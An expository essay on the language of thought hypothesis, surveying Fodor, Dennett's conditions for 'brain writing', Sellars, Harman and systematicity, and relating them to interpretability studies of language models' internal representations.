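# Do brains and neural networks contain words and sentences? The search for language-like structure in internal representations

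## What it would mean for a brain or a network to contain sentences

The language of thought hypothesis is the proposal, in philosophy and cognitive science, that thinking takes place in an inner system of symbols with words, sentences and a grammar. Philosophers often call this system Mentalese. If the proposal is right about humans, a person's brain contains physical items that express her beliefs much as ink marks express the statements in a book. The same question now arises for artificial neural networks, the computing systems behind language models such as Anthropic's Claude. These models take in and produce words, but hold only numbers in between.

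A standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, is the belief that whales are mammals. According to the hypothesis, someone with this belief has an inner word for whales, another for mammals, and an inner sentence that combines them. Suppose she also has an inner sentence meaning that Moby Dick is a whale. When she concludes that Moby Dick is a mammal, holding the first two sentences causes her to hold a third, which reuses the name from one and "mammal" from the other. Everyone agrees that drawing this conclusion involves some activity in her brain. Under the hypothesis, that activity also has parts, and the same parts recur in other thoughts.

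### Words, parts and grammar

An internal state is a representation if it stands for something and the system uses it that way. Tree rings don't meet the second condition. They vary with past rainfall, and a botanist can infer the rainfall from them, but nothing in the tree does.

The word "whale" is a type, a repeatable kind, and each occurrence of it on a page is a token. In a brain, the tokens would be events in nervous tissue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts as events both passing episodes, such as forming an intention to drink orange juice, and enduring states, such as a longstanding belief that Lincoln was president. So to say that a brain contains a word for whales is to say that events of one kind recur across different thoughts about whales. It is hard to say what would make two such events the same word.

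A constituent is a part of a complex representation that has its own meaning and can recur elsewhere. *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (Porot and Mandelbaum, 2025) gives the example of the thought that the candidate from Trenton has a toupee. Its constituents include "the candidate from Trenton" and "has a toupee", but not "Trenton has". Pictures seem to lack constituents in this sense. Deleting "red" from "a red dog" leaves "a dog", but in a picture of a red dog, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.

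Syntax is the set of rules for combining constituents, stated without reference to their meanings. English syntax permits "the wave crashed on the beach" but not "beach the on crashed wave the." A representation has a compositional semantics if its meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they are arranged. For example, "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" contain the same words but differ in meaning because the order differs. These terms help describe what researchers are looking for without assuming that it exists. A word-analogue is an internal item that recurs in different combinations and makes the same contribution to each, and a sentence-analogue is a structure of word-analogues that is true or false.

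### The minimal hypothesis

In its minimal form, the hypothesis makes two claims. The first concerns propositional attitudes, the states that people describe with a "that" clause, such as beliefs, desires and hopes. It holds that a person believes that whales are mammals if and only if she stands in a certain relation to an inner representation that means that whales are mammals. The relation counts as belief, rather than hope or fear, because of its functional role. The representation serves as a premise in reasoning and combines with desires to produce action. Philosophers say for short that the representation is in her "belief box". The second claim is that thinking is a causal sequence of such representations.

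The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's earlier entry, *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), explains the appeal of mental sentences. On the more orthodox view, belief relates a thinker directly to a proposition, which is an abstract object, and it is puzzling how an abstract object could influence what anyone does. A mental sentence is a physical intermediary that expresses the proposition and can cause other events in the brain.

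The second claim is that these representations are compositional. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher most closely associated with the hypothesis, insisted on reading this as a claim about the mental state itself. Fodor observed that practically everyone grants that *what* a person believes is complex when she believes that P and Q. It does not follow that her state of believing it is complex. A single switch on a control panel could mean that both pumps are running even though no part of the switch means that the first pump is running. On Fodor's version, someone who intends that P and Q has a structure with two parts in her intention box, and one part is a token of the same type that would be there if she intended only that P. The main argument for such parts is that thought is systematic, meaning that people who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

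Fodor restricted the first claim to cases where a belief has some effect, such as when a person uses it in reasoning. Most people believe, in some sense, that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but few have ever considered the matter, and it would be odd to suppose that their heads already contained that sentence. Failing to find an inner sentence for a belief that has no such effect therefore does not refute the hypothesis.

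Researchers have not settled how language-like a system must be to count as a language of thought. Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, requires constituents that play the roles of subject and predicate, atomic sentences made of them, and complex sentences made of those. This is stricter than the minimal form, which leaves open the kind of composition involved. Porot and Mandelbaum describe a looser standard, a cluster of six properties that tend to occur together: discrete constituents, independence of an element from the role it fills, predicates that apply to arguments, logical operators, automatic transitions between thoughts based on the thoughts' structure, and abstract content. Experimenters can test each property's predictions separately, but the standard leaves unclear whether a system with only a few of the properties is a language of thought.

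### Three stronger claims

Writers often add claims to the minimal hypothesis, and each can be true or false independently of the others. One is that inner sentences have logical structure, with counterparts of "and", "or", "not", "if", "some" and "all". Most defenders accept this, and some would not call anything a mental language if it lacked that structure.

Another claim is that thinking is computation over inner sentences. In the classical version, which Fodor defended, the computation resembles that of a Turing machine, an idealised device that manipulates symbols in memory by fixed rules. One can accept inner sentences but reject this account of how they are processed. The philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson, for example, favoured compositional representations that a neural network processes in its own way. Piccinini distinguishes the positions by whether the symbols are digital,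 and argues that what neuroscientists know about nervous systems rules out a digital language of thought in the brain. Piccinini's alternative keeps representations that mirror some of the structure of natural language, but ordinary neural processes operate on them and respond to many features besides syntax. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache take an intermediate position. Their 2026 commentary with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a "quasi-symbolic" language of thought that runs on continuous biological hardware yet behaves in an all-or-none manner.

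The strongest additional claim is that the computation responds only to the form of the symbols. Suppose a machine stores strings of marks and follows one rule. When it has a string of the form "Fs are Gs" and another of the form "*a* is an F", it writes "*a* is a G". To apply the rule, the machine only has to detect that the same mark fills the F position in both strings. It doesn't need to know what the marks mean, but whenever the two inputs are true, the output is true as well. Fodor took this to explain how a physical object could reason sensibly, because the shapes of its symbols can correspond to their meanings.

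A well-known worry is that if mental processes respond only to the form of inner sentences, meaning appears to play no part in explaining behavior. Yet a person's intention to go to the grocery store and not the post office surely helps to explain where she walks. Philosophers including Ned Block, Tyler Burge and Christopher Peacocke prefer to say that mental computation can be sensitive to meaning too. Their disagreement with Fodor is not about whether inner sentences exist. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, point out that a mind could in principle have the invalid rule "if F then G; G; therefore F" built into it. This rule is as formal as any valid one but can lead from truths to falsehoods, so bad reasoning is weak evidence against a language of thought.

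### From Ockham to Fodor

Plato compared thought to speech, describing thinking as a dialogue of the soul with itself (Meier-Oeser, *Mental Language and Mental Representation*). William of Ockham gave the first systematic theory in the *Summa Logicae* of about 1323. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation in Medieval Philosophy*, Ockham held that an individual thing causes a concept of itself in the mind, and that this concept then serves as a word for the thing, an atomic unit that can be combined with others into mental sentences. The theory faded in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Wilfrid Sellars revived the idea in the 1950s and wrote of "mentalese" in 1964, and Gilbert Harman appears to have been the first to use "language of thought" in the present sense, in 1968. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor made the idea a hypothesis of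 cognitive science, arguing that the best psychological theories of the day already presupposed it. Fodor's Mentalese is closer to the formal languages of logic and computing than to English or any other spoken language, and a creature would need it before it could learn to speak. Rey therefore allows, in *Language of thought* (1998), that chimpanzees might have a language of thought. A rival tradition, going back to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, holds that people think in the language they learned as children, once they have internalised it.

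### Maps and images

Sentences are not the only structured representations. In *Thinking with maps*, Camp (2007) complains that philosophers assume a very tight fit between language and thought and neglect the maps, charts and diagrams that people use all the time. What a map represents depends on what its parts represent and where they lie. A map may therefore satisfy the compositional half of the minimal hypothesis without being much like a sentence.

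Maps seem unable to express some logical relations that sentences can. There is no evident way to draw the negation of a map, or a map that means "either this layout or that one". Yet people can believe that if Domingo does not sing, then either Dudamel will conduct or the concert will be off. Pictures also show too much at once. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that someone may judge that a blue box sits on a red box without judging that the red box lies beneath the blue one, and that it is hard to see which of these judgments a picture of the boxes would express.

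The differences between sentences, pictures and maps are not always sharp. A picture of a park without rabbits can convey some of what "there is no rabbit in the park" does, so an animal that appears to reason with "not" may be doing something simpler. Some philosophers argue that maps, like sentences, contain predicates. Porot and Mandelbaum describe a possible hybrid in which a mind can join two maps with a logical word, as in "map 1 or map 2".

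Many cognitive scientists, including Fodor, are pluralists, who hold that minds use several formats for different jobs. There is good evidence for at least one format besides sentences. The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in 1948 that rats navigate by inner maps, and most researchers now accept that mammals do. Perception also combines a representation of an object's shape with one of its size, with no sign of "if" or "or". So finding reusable parts in a brain or a network is not enough to show that it contains sentences. Finding parts that work as predicates or logical words would be much stronger evidence.

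### What an investigator can record

Introspection is little help here. Salje (2019), in *Talking Our Way To Systematicity*, remarks that people do not literally find sentences running through their streams of consciousness, so we have to infer the format of thought from patterns in how people think. The other option is to examine the brain or network directly.

A fine electrode in the brain can record the brief electrical pulses, called spikes, of a single neuron. Arrays of electrodes record many neurons together, and the pattern across the group may carry information that no single neuron carries. Functional magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood oxygen from outside the skull, in small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. It blurs together events that occur within the same second or so. None of these methods completely records what a brain does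 during a thought.

A language model is far more accessible than a brain. It passes text through a series of stages called layers, and at each layer it holds long lists of numbers called activation vectors. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares these to neural activity. An investigator can read every number and run the same text again with some of the numbers changed.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) prints a grammarian's tree diagram of a sentence beside a network's vector for the same sentence. The vector is a block of decimals with no visible parts. A toy example in the paper shows why we can't judge a vector's structure by its appearance. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA can be written as [3, 1], which anyone can read. Stretching, rotating and shifting the whole space of such pairs makes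 the numbers unreadable to a person, but the pairs keep their systematic arrangement, and a network can easily undo the transformation.

Researchers rely on two kinds of tool. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject, from a system's internal activity. An intervention is a deliberate change to that activity, made to test whether behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) replaced the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while Claude was answering four questions about France. The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. A pattern that makes the same contribution to four different tasks is a fair candidate for a word-analogue. But the readout from these patterns is a list of words, with nothing to indicate who did what to whom.

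### Representing a grammar and having one

Whether a language model represents the grammar of English sentences is a different question from whether its own representations have a grammar, though the two are easy to confuse. A warning light that comes on whenever a sentence on a screen has a plural subject represents a grammatical fact, but the light has no syntax. Conversely, a chimpanzee with a language of thought would have representations with syntax, but none of them would be about syntax. A successful probe for plural subjects shows that a model represents this feature of English grammar, but it does not settle whether the model's representations have a grammar of their own.

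Popular writing also uses the term "language of thought" more loosely. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude has "a kind of universal 'language of thought'" because some of the same internal features become active for English, French and Chinese versions of a question. This is evidence of concepts common to several languages, which amount at most to a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't show whether those concepts combine by rules.

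Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, explains the distinction using data types in programming. Something counts as a list rather than a set because of what one can do with it and what stays the same afterwards. A list can be sorted and its items keep their places, while a set has no order. A picture of a network diagram may carry all the information in the diagram but not support the operations that a program performs on one. Similarly, Klein argues, transformers (the type of network behind current language models) must represent facts about linguistic structure, since their output would otherwise be inexplicable, but their own format supports at best a linear ordering of elements, and human language requires something richer. Klein bases this conclusion on the architecture of simple transformers, and the paper was released as an unfinished draft.

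Evidence from trained networks points the other way. McCoy and colleagues gave a model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and edited its internal vector to move "clever" from subject adjective to object adjective. The model then behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". Across the four domains they tested in one model, GPT-OSS-20b, such edits had the intended effect about 90 per cent of the time. The network's vector, unlike a warning light, evidently has parts that can be moved, although McCoy and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that the network only approximates a system of symbols.

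## The argument from sentence tokens, and Dennett's conditions for brain writing

Philosophers argued that the brain contains sentences long before anyone could look for them. One argument starts from ordinary writing. The sentence "Paul is in Pittsburgh" on a sheet of paper is a physical object made of ink marks. It also has a meaning, and it is true or false. Its meaning depends on its parts, since "Paul" stands for a man and "Pittsburgh" for a city, and the same words appear in other sentences about either. Someone's belief that Paul is in Pittsburgh is likewise about Paul and Pittsburgh, and it is true or false. If the mind depends wholly on the brain, the belief is also a physical state of that person. So perhaps it too has parts, one for Paul and one for being in Pittsburgh.

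As it stands, the argument is only an analogy. The ink marks and the belief are both physical and both have a meaning, but it does not follow that the belief, like the ink marks, has meaningful parts. The switch that means both pumps are running is physical and meaningful, but no part of it means anything. Sellars and Harman each gave reasons for taking the analogy further.

### Thoughts as inner speech

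A token of the word "cat" written in pencil has a size and a shape, and a spoken one has a pitch and a duration. Every token of a word must have some such properties besides its meaning. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Daniel Dennett (1975) reports that Sellars applied this point to the mind in a 1964 article. Sellars held that mental acts are tokens that express propositions, that they must therefore have a "determinate factual character", and that they are probably best identified with events in the nervous system.

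This gives every thought a physical character, but the argument for inner sentences also requires thoughts to have separate physical parts. A thought could have a physical character as a whole, such as a pattern of firing in some region, without having one part for Paul and another for Pittsburgh.

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Sellars had earlier told a story to explain why people talk about thoughts as if they were speech. People in an imaginary community can describe behaviour and discuss what utterances mean, but have no concept of inner thought. A genius named Jones notices that they behave intelligently even when silent, and proposes that speech aloud is the last stage of a process that begins with "inner speech". On his theory, when a hungry person says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, the hunger and the inner utterance cause the eating, not the audible utterance.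 Jones describes inner utterances in the terms already used for speech, so they too can mean things and be about things.

Jones has built a theory on a model, as physicists did when they explained the behaviour of gases by the motions of unseen molecules, and he limits how far the model applies. He says that inner speech involves no hidden tongue or sound and does not consist in imagining words. The theory does not mention nerves, and although Sellars allows that the inner episodes may "turn out" to be events in the cerebral cortex, he warns against identifying them with such events too early. The story makes it reasonable to say that thoughts have meanings, but it leaves open whether they have words as parts or whether that feature of speech, like the tongue, does not carry over.

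In *Wittgenstein and Sellars on Thinking*, Brandt gives a reason to reject the comparison altogether. We can identify an utterance by its sound or by its meaning, but we can identify a thought only by what it is about. Nobody has a thought and then wonders what it means, as they might with a foreign sentence. If so, thoughts are not tokens in the way that ink marks are. One could reply that this only describes how people identify their own thoughts. A neuroscientist who found that the same brain activity always accompanied the same thought could also identify the thought by that activity, although a follower of Wittgenstein might answer that the activity only accompanies the thought and is not the thought itself.

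### From representation to an inner language

Harman (1973) gave a shorter argument in *Thought*. People have beliefs and desires that influence what they do, so a good psychological theory must include states that play the same role and represent things in the same way. Harman argued that wherever there is this kind of representation, there is a system of representation, which we may identify with the inner language in which a person thinks. Harman considered this conclusion trivial, because having an inner language in this sense just means having mental states that represent things.

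Harman develops the argument in a later essay, *Is There Mental Representation?*, where he claims that it cannot be a brute fact about a mental state that it represents Paul's being in Pittsburgh. The state must share something with states that represent Paul in other cities, and something else with states that represent other people in Pittsburgh. These shared aspects work as a mental name and a mental predicate. Everyday explanations of what people want seem to require mental logical words too. Suppose Ned wants to hold a conference in Pittsburgh because he wants Paul to be there and believes Paul will be there if Ned holds one. We understand this because we know that someone who wants P, and believes that P will happen if Q does, may come to want Q. That principle applies to Ned only if his belief has the structure of an "if" sentence.

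Each step of the argument can be disputed. Some philosophers and psychologists deny from the outset that believing something involves an inner representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* lists among them the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, the psychologist James Gibson and, in his later work, Dennett.

Harman had doubts about this too. Almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, but few people have ever represented that sum to themselves. They can just answer at once if asked. If that ability is enough for this belief, it might be enough for all beliefs, and then in talking about beliefs we would be interpreting people rather than describing causes inside them. Harman considered the reply that anyone with an unstated belief is at least disposed to form an inner representation of it, but the disposition might only be to say the answer aloud.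 He also considered the reply that animals and infants, who have beliefs but cannot speak, must have inner representations, though some philosophers deny that they have beliefs in the full sense.

The remaining argument was a modest one from common sense, which treats some beliefs as real causes and explains unstated beliefs as obvious consequences of those. Harman knew of no clearly better account, but he was far from calling the inner language trivial. He described the evidence for mental representation as extremely weak and allowed that psychologists might develop a theory that gives it no important role.

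Someone who accepts inner representations can still deny that they form a system. Dennett imagines a row of nine light bulbs, each either on or off. They can form 512 patterns, enough to stand for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, anyone who knows the rule can read patterns she has never seen. If the numbers were assigned to the patterns at random, the code would carry just as much information, but no bulb would make a regular contribution to the number, and learning some of the assignments would not let anyone predict the others. Dennett thought that the brain obviously uses codes with no learnable system at some levels, where the information is narrow. But a random code needs a separate entry for every message, so it is a poor model for thoughts if there is no limit to how many a person can have.

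A system of representation also need not be a language, as maps show. Harman accepted that much mental representation may resemble pictures, maps or diagrams, and claimed only that some of it is in ordinary language. Harman argued in *Language, thought, and communication* (1975) that English becomes part of the system that an English speaker thinks with. Part of the evidence was that people learning a second language at some point stop translating and begin to "think in" it.

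Harman contrasted this with the view that people decode what they hear into a separate inner code, and held that compositional semantics makes sense only on the decoding view. So a person could accept every step of Harman's argument without accepting Fodor's hypothesis, which requires an inner language that has a compositional semantics and comes before any spoken language.

### Six conditions for brain writing

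Dennett took up Harman's argument to ask whether a scientist could someday read a person's beliefs from the brain. In one example, an art critic named Sam maintains that his son's paintings are good. He may believe this because love has blinded him, or he may know that they are bad and be loyally helping his son. Since he would never admit to helping him, nothing he ever does will distinguish the two cases. Many people still feel that Sam must have one belief or the other. If he does, a scientist might work out the brain's code from the beliefs that Sam openly expresses and then use it to decipher the hidden one.

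Brain writing requires more than an inner language. The language must exist physically in the brain, which few would dispute, and an investigator must be able to work out its details from the brain's structure and its effects on behaviour. The second requirement is less certain to be met, since the brain might use a system that no outsider could detect. Dennett suspected that the idea was incoherent but could not prove it, and instead set out six conditions that any case of brain writing would have to meet.

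Brain writing must have a *generative grammar*, so that someone who knows its finite vocabulary and rules can work out sentences she has not yet examined. Otherwise a scientist could not use Sam's open beliefs to read his hidden ones. The brain may use several inner languages, as long as they are finite in number and it has mechanisms to interpret between them. But claiming that each belief is in a different language amounts to admitting that there is no brain writing.

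*Differences in syntax must correspond to physical differences.* Some finite test must distinguish the tokens of one type from those of another. The tokens of a type must fall into a finite number of physical kinds, but they need not all be alike. A spoken "cat" and a written "cat", for example, share no physical feature that other words lack. Brain words might differ in location instead of shape, and electrical potential might indicate what order indicates on a page. This condition leaves open what makes physically different tokens the same word, which many philosophers would say is their function.

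The tokens must also be *physically salient*, so that a fairly simple detector, such as a frequency filter, could find them. Dennett called this a practical point, because brain writing would be illegible if the similarities between tokens were too complex and diffuse. Research at the time made such complexity seem rather plausible. The obstacle is smaller today, at least in artificial networks, because a trained probe can detect a pattern spread over thousands of numbers, which simple detectors cannot do.

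A system of marks could have grammar, physical difference and salience and still have nothing to do with what the person believes. Dennett therefore required the decoded sentences to fit the person's biography, meaning that they should mostly match common knowledge and the beliefs and desires the person shows openly. If they did not, the scientist would have found a marvel of some other kind, like the Lord's Prayer in freckles on a man's back. More realistically, the scientist might find a code in the brain that gives accurate information about the tension of the eye muscles and the curvature of the lens. This would reveal a lot about how the brain controls perception, but it would not be the code for the person's beliefs, because people do not ordinarily have beliefs about such things.

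Brain writing needs a *reader*, a mechanism that connects the writing to the causes of action. Even if sentences expressing a person's beliefs covered the whole cortex, we would not have a theory until we knew what used them. In the locust, for example, researchers found an accurate neural code for wing position that the insect apparently does not use.

Dennett (1977), in *Critical Notice of J. Fodor, The Language of Thought*, credits computers with showing how sentences in the head could be read without a little person inside who understands them, and another little person inside that one. An instruction in a computer sets the right machinery in motion through a great deal of switching, and nobody inside has to understand it. There is a precedent in biology, where people once wondered how a sperm cell could contain a description of a human being when nothing in the cell could read it. DNA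 turned out to be a code of roughly this sort, along with machinery that reads and copies it.

The last condition is *general consistency*. Suppose the translation yields "My brother is an only child", or both "All dogs are vicious" and "My dog is sweet-tempered". If the person refuses to assert these things, the translation is wrong. If he does assert them, the scientist has discovered a disorder, which Dennett likens to a tumour that makes people assent to sentences. A little inconsistency is acceptable, but someone whose sentences were illogical on a large scale would not count as having beliefs.

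### Tom's older brother

A scientist who can read brain writing ought to be able to write it. Dennett imagines a scientist who can do any rewiring, however delicate, and who tries to give a man called Tom the false belief "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". Later, a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, and Tom says he has an older brother living in Cleveland. The friend asks for the brother's name. If the rewiring has left Tom's reason intact, he will be astonished at what he has just said and take it back. If it has damaged his reason, he may say he doesn't know the name, and insist both that he is an only child and that he has an older brother.

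In both cases, the scientist has given Tom only a tendency to say a sentence, not a new belief. Someone who believed that he had a brother would also believe that his parents had another son, and would have either memories of the brother or an explanation for lacking them. Dennett concludes that wiring in one belief requires wiring in many others that cohere with it, perhaps indefinitely many. He does not conclude that wiring in beliefs is impossible, or that there is no brain writing.

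A follower of Fodor can agree with all of this, since Tom's sentence does not serve as a premise in his reasoning and so was never in his belief box. The example does rule out the cruder view that having the right inscription somewhere in the brain is enough to have the belief.

The philosopher Joan Straumanis suggested to Dennett that Tom might instead unconsciously invent a web of beliefs to protect the inserted one, and there was some experimental evidence for this outcome. It would help defenders of inner sentences, because a single inscription would have had many effects that fit its meaning. Experimenters who edit individual facts in language models can look for something similar by checking whether the change spreads to related answers.

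### The storage problem

Writing that met all six conditions would take up space in the brain. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, estimated that a machine would need around a hundred thousand items of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million, if well organised, should be enough for a very great intelligence. A brain could hold that many, but Dennett thought the estimate much too low because it leaves out facts too obvious to mention. A person who knows that salt is sodium chloride also knows that it is not sugar, that it is neither green nor oily, that it is good on potatoes and on eggs, and that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant. She could think of more than a thousand such facts about salt, and as many about each of thousands of other subjects. Arithmetic alone includes infinitely many facts, and no brain has room for a sentence for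 each, however small the writing.

It is also hard to say when the brain would have written all these sentences. Dennett's example is the belief that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats. Most adults have believed this for years but were not born believing it, so they must have acquired the belief sometime in childhood. Yet it is implausible that they ever considered and confirmed the hypothesis, even unconsciously, or that they worked it out from other things they knew.

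Philosophers call beliefs of this kind tacit. The obvious solution is to store a core set of sentences and derive the rest when needed, using a device Dennett calls an extrapolator-deducer. Someone who hears the question about zebras retrieves a few facts about wild animals and clothing and draws the conclusion. Before that, she believed it only in the sense that she could easily infer it.

Fodor similarly restricts the hypothesis to beliefs that have some effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". A person needs no inner sentence about zebras and overcoats until the question comes up and they consciously judge the matter. This removes the need for infinite storage, but the hypothesis then covers only some of what people ordinarily call beliefs. Fodor accepted the mismatch because he wanted to find states that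 resemble everyday beliefs and can support a science, not to preserve everyday usage.

### A regress of rules

An extrapolator-deducer needs knowledge of its own. Suppose that the library contains "All cats are black" and "My cat is brown". To recognise the contradiction, the device needs to have the information that black things are not brown, and the information that this fact, out of everything in the library, is relevant here. If it stores information about relevance as sentences too, it will need another extrapolator-deducer to retrieve the right ones, which will need another for the same reason, and so on.

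Dennett compares the difficulty to one in Lewis Carroll's dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". The Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not the conclusion. Achilles asks it to accept a further statement, that if the premises are true then so is the conclusion. The Tortoise agrees, and Achilles adds the statement to the premises. But the Tortoise still does not draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another statement to connect the longer list of premises to the conclusion. Adding statements will never be enough, because at some point the Tortoise has to make the inference.

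Builders of computer models had run into this problem in practice. Dennett cites one team that found that storing only propositions in memory hinders drawing conclusions from experience.

Dennett concludes that writing is a dependent form of information storage. A text is useless without something that can use it, and that ability cannot consist entirely of more text. So the brain must store at least some of its information in another way. This is compatible with a language of thought. The simple machine that goes from "Fs are Gs" and "*a* is an F" to "*a* is a G" is built to follow its rule and contains no sentence stating it, so no regress begins. The argument refutes the idea that a brain could store everything a person knows as sentences. In a 1978 postscript, Dennett added that researchers in artificial intelligence had made progress in studying the trade-off between storing information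 explicitly and storing it in the organisation of a system.

### Judgments and beliefs

The brain might store some information as sentences even if it cannot store everything that way. Dennett describes a driver who notices that something about a familiar road has changed, perhaps because somebody has painted the shutters of a house. Her brain must have kept some information about how the road used to look, but she could not have put it into words. Facts that people learn through language, such as Thanksgiving always being on a Thursday, are better candidates for brain writing.

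Storing a sentence is different from believing it. In Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, a character reads in a journal that Balzac was married in Berditchev. Dennett remembered the line and would have given it as an answer for a thousand dollars, but did not count it as a belief. For the same reason, an official who found the words of a pledge of allegiance in a suspect's brain could not tell from them whether the suspect was loyal.

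Beliefs can also change too smoothly for sentences to seem a natural way to store them. Someone watching a shell game has a belief at every moment about which shell hides the pea. Her brain seems unlikely to keep up by rapidly writing and erasing sentences such as "Now it's left" and "Now it's center".

Dennett thought that brain writing was much more workable for judgments, the thoughts people have one at a time and at particular times, than for beliefs. Judgments don't require infinite storage, because a finite mechanism with a grammar could form any of an infinite number of them as needed. They are also definite in a way that beliefs often are not. If it occurs to someone that our mothers bore us, she knows whether she is thinking of birth or of boredom, even though the English words are ambiguous. An inner token of the judgment would therefore need, in addition to the words, something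 to mark which meaning and grammatical structure she has in mind. A recording of activity during a task may catch a judgment as it occurs, but it may miss a long-held belief that plays no part in the task.

But reading judgments would not settle the case of Sam. Suppose his last thought is that he can take comfort in having fathered a great artist. He could be deceiving himself, so a scientist who deciphered the thought would still not know what he believed. Dennett then questions the intuition that made brain writing attractive, that there must be a fact about which belief Sam had. If both accounts of Sam explain and predict everything he does, there may be no such fact. Brain writing would guarantee a physical difference between the two cases, but we cannot use our confidence that there is a difference as evidence for brain writing.

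### The chess program's queen

Tacit beliefs like the one about zebras don't affect behaviour until someone asks about them. A harder case for Fodor is a belief that seems to guide behaviour all the time but appears nowhere in the system as a sentence. Dennett heard the designer of a chess program criticise a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful, because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet although the rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency emerged from the way the whole program operated. Dennett saw no reason to expect a closer connection between people's beliefs and the processes in their brains.

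The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out Fodor's answer, which distinguishes representations from the rules for handling them. The chess program explicitly represents the positions of the pieces, and perhaps some of the rules for moving them. It never consults a rule about bringing out the queen, so the hypothesis does not imply that it contains one. People likewise make valid deductions without looking up the laws of logic. A system needs to represent a rule explicitly only when consulting the rule is one of the steps that produce its behaviour.

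The answer works for the program, and it fits the Tortoise's lesson that some rules must operate without being stated. But it leaves open how many human beliefs are like the program's belief about its queen and how many are like its representation of where the pieces are. When we say that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain, we may be reporting a step in her thinking or describing a pattern in her behavior. Fodor's hypothesis predicts a sentence in her brain only in the first case.

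Another of Dennett's examples suggests that belief, in the everyday sense, doesn't depend on a particular internal notation or set of computations. Suppose that researchers discover all the computational processes in a woman named Mary and build a robot, Ruth, that reproduces them. They build a second robot, Sally, whose program is equivalent to Ruth's but uses a different notation and computations. Sally may make different errors from Mary's and take longer to respond. Yet if Mary believes something, saying that Ruth and Sally believe it too is just as useful for predicting actions. Dennett concludes that psychologists who study the actual processes in people's heads may not be studying beliefs.

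Fodor had evidence that some of these processes involve representations in a particular form. People find it easier to take all the spades out of a deck of cards than to leave in all the cards that are not spades, though both instructions require the same result. Those given the second instruction do worse unless they think to rephrase it as the first. This difference is hard to explain unless they work from some internal version of the instruction whose form affects their performance. Dennett granted that such findings show there is really something that functions in some ways like a representation. But this explanation was much less plausible for insects, which also seem able to learn simple concepts, than for people sorting cards, and Dennett asked how far down the animal kingdom Fodor meant to extend it.

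Dennett thought that a brain's structure mattered. A brain as uniform as jelly could not think, because not every structure can perform every function. He and Fodor disagreed over whether the structure has to match the sentences and calculations that we use to describe a creature's reasoning. If hamsters made decisions according to probability theory, Fodor's reasoning would seem to imply that their brains contained tokens of the theory's formulas. Dennett found no argument for this in Fodor's book and did not believe it.

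## Why recombining thoughts are taken to need recombining parts

Eleven years after Dennett's review, Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published an argument of the kind that Dennett had looked for and not found. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units. Each unit adds up the activity reaching it through weighted connections and passes on a result, and the network learns by changing the weights. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that mental abilities come in families, and that anyone who has one ability in a family has the others too. They argued that this makes sense only if thoughts share parts.

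### Thoughts without limit

People seem able to think indefinitely many new thoughts, an ability called productivity. Porot and Mandelbaum illustrate it with the question of how many kilograms of fresh citrus reach Antarctic research stations each year, which few people have ever wondered about but anyone can understand at once. Someone who can think about John's daughter can also think about John's daughter's daughter, and the series has no obvious end. A finite brain can't store all these thoughts separately, but it could build each one from a limited stock of parts, using a rule that can be applied to its own results.

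This argument's weakness is that people only ever think a finite number of thoughts, so it depends on separating what a mind could do in principle from what it does with limited time and memory. Fodor and Pylyshyn defended this separation by pointing out that people understand more when they have extra time or a pencil and paper, which seem to add resources rather than knowledge. Similarly, a longer tape gives a Turing machine more memory without changing its program. But adding units to a neural network changes its connections, which are its program.

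David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, doubted that unlimited thought was essential to the human mind. They pointed out that people can barely follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", even though it applies a simple rule only twice. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat, which also puts clauses inside clauses, so repeated use of a rule can't be what makes the first sentence hard. This doesn't show that the ability is unlimited, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to leave that question open because they had another argument that didn't depend on it.

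### John loves the girl

A tourist may learn from a phrase book how to ask for coffee with sugar and milk in Turkish without being able to say anything else in the language. But any native English speaker who knows how to say that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. It applies to grammar but not to vocabulary, which people learn piece by piece. A person can know the word "cat" without knowing what a deciduous conifer is.

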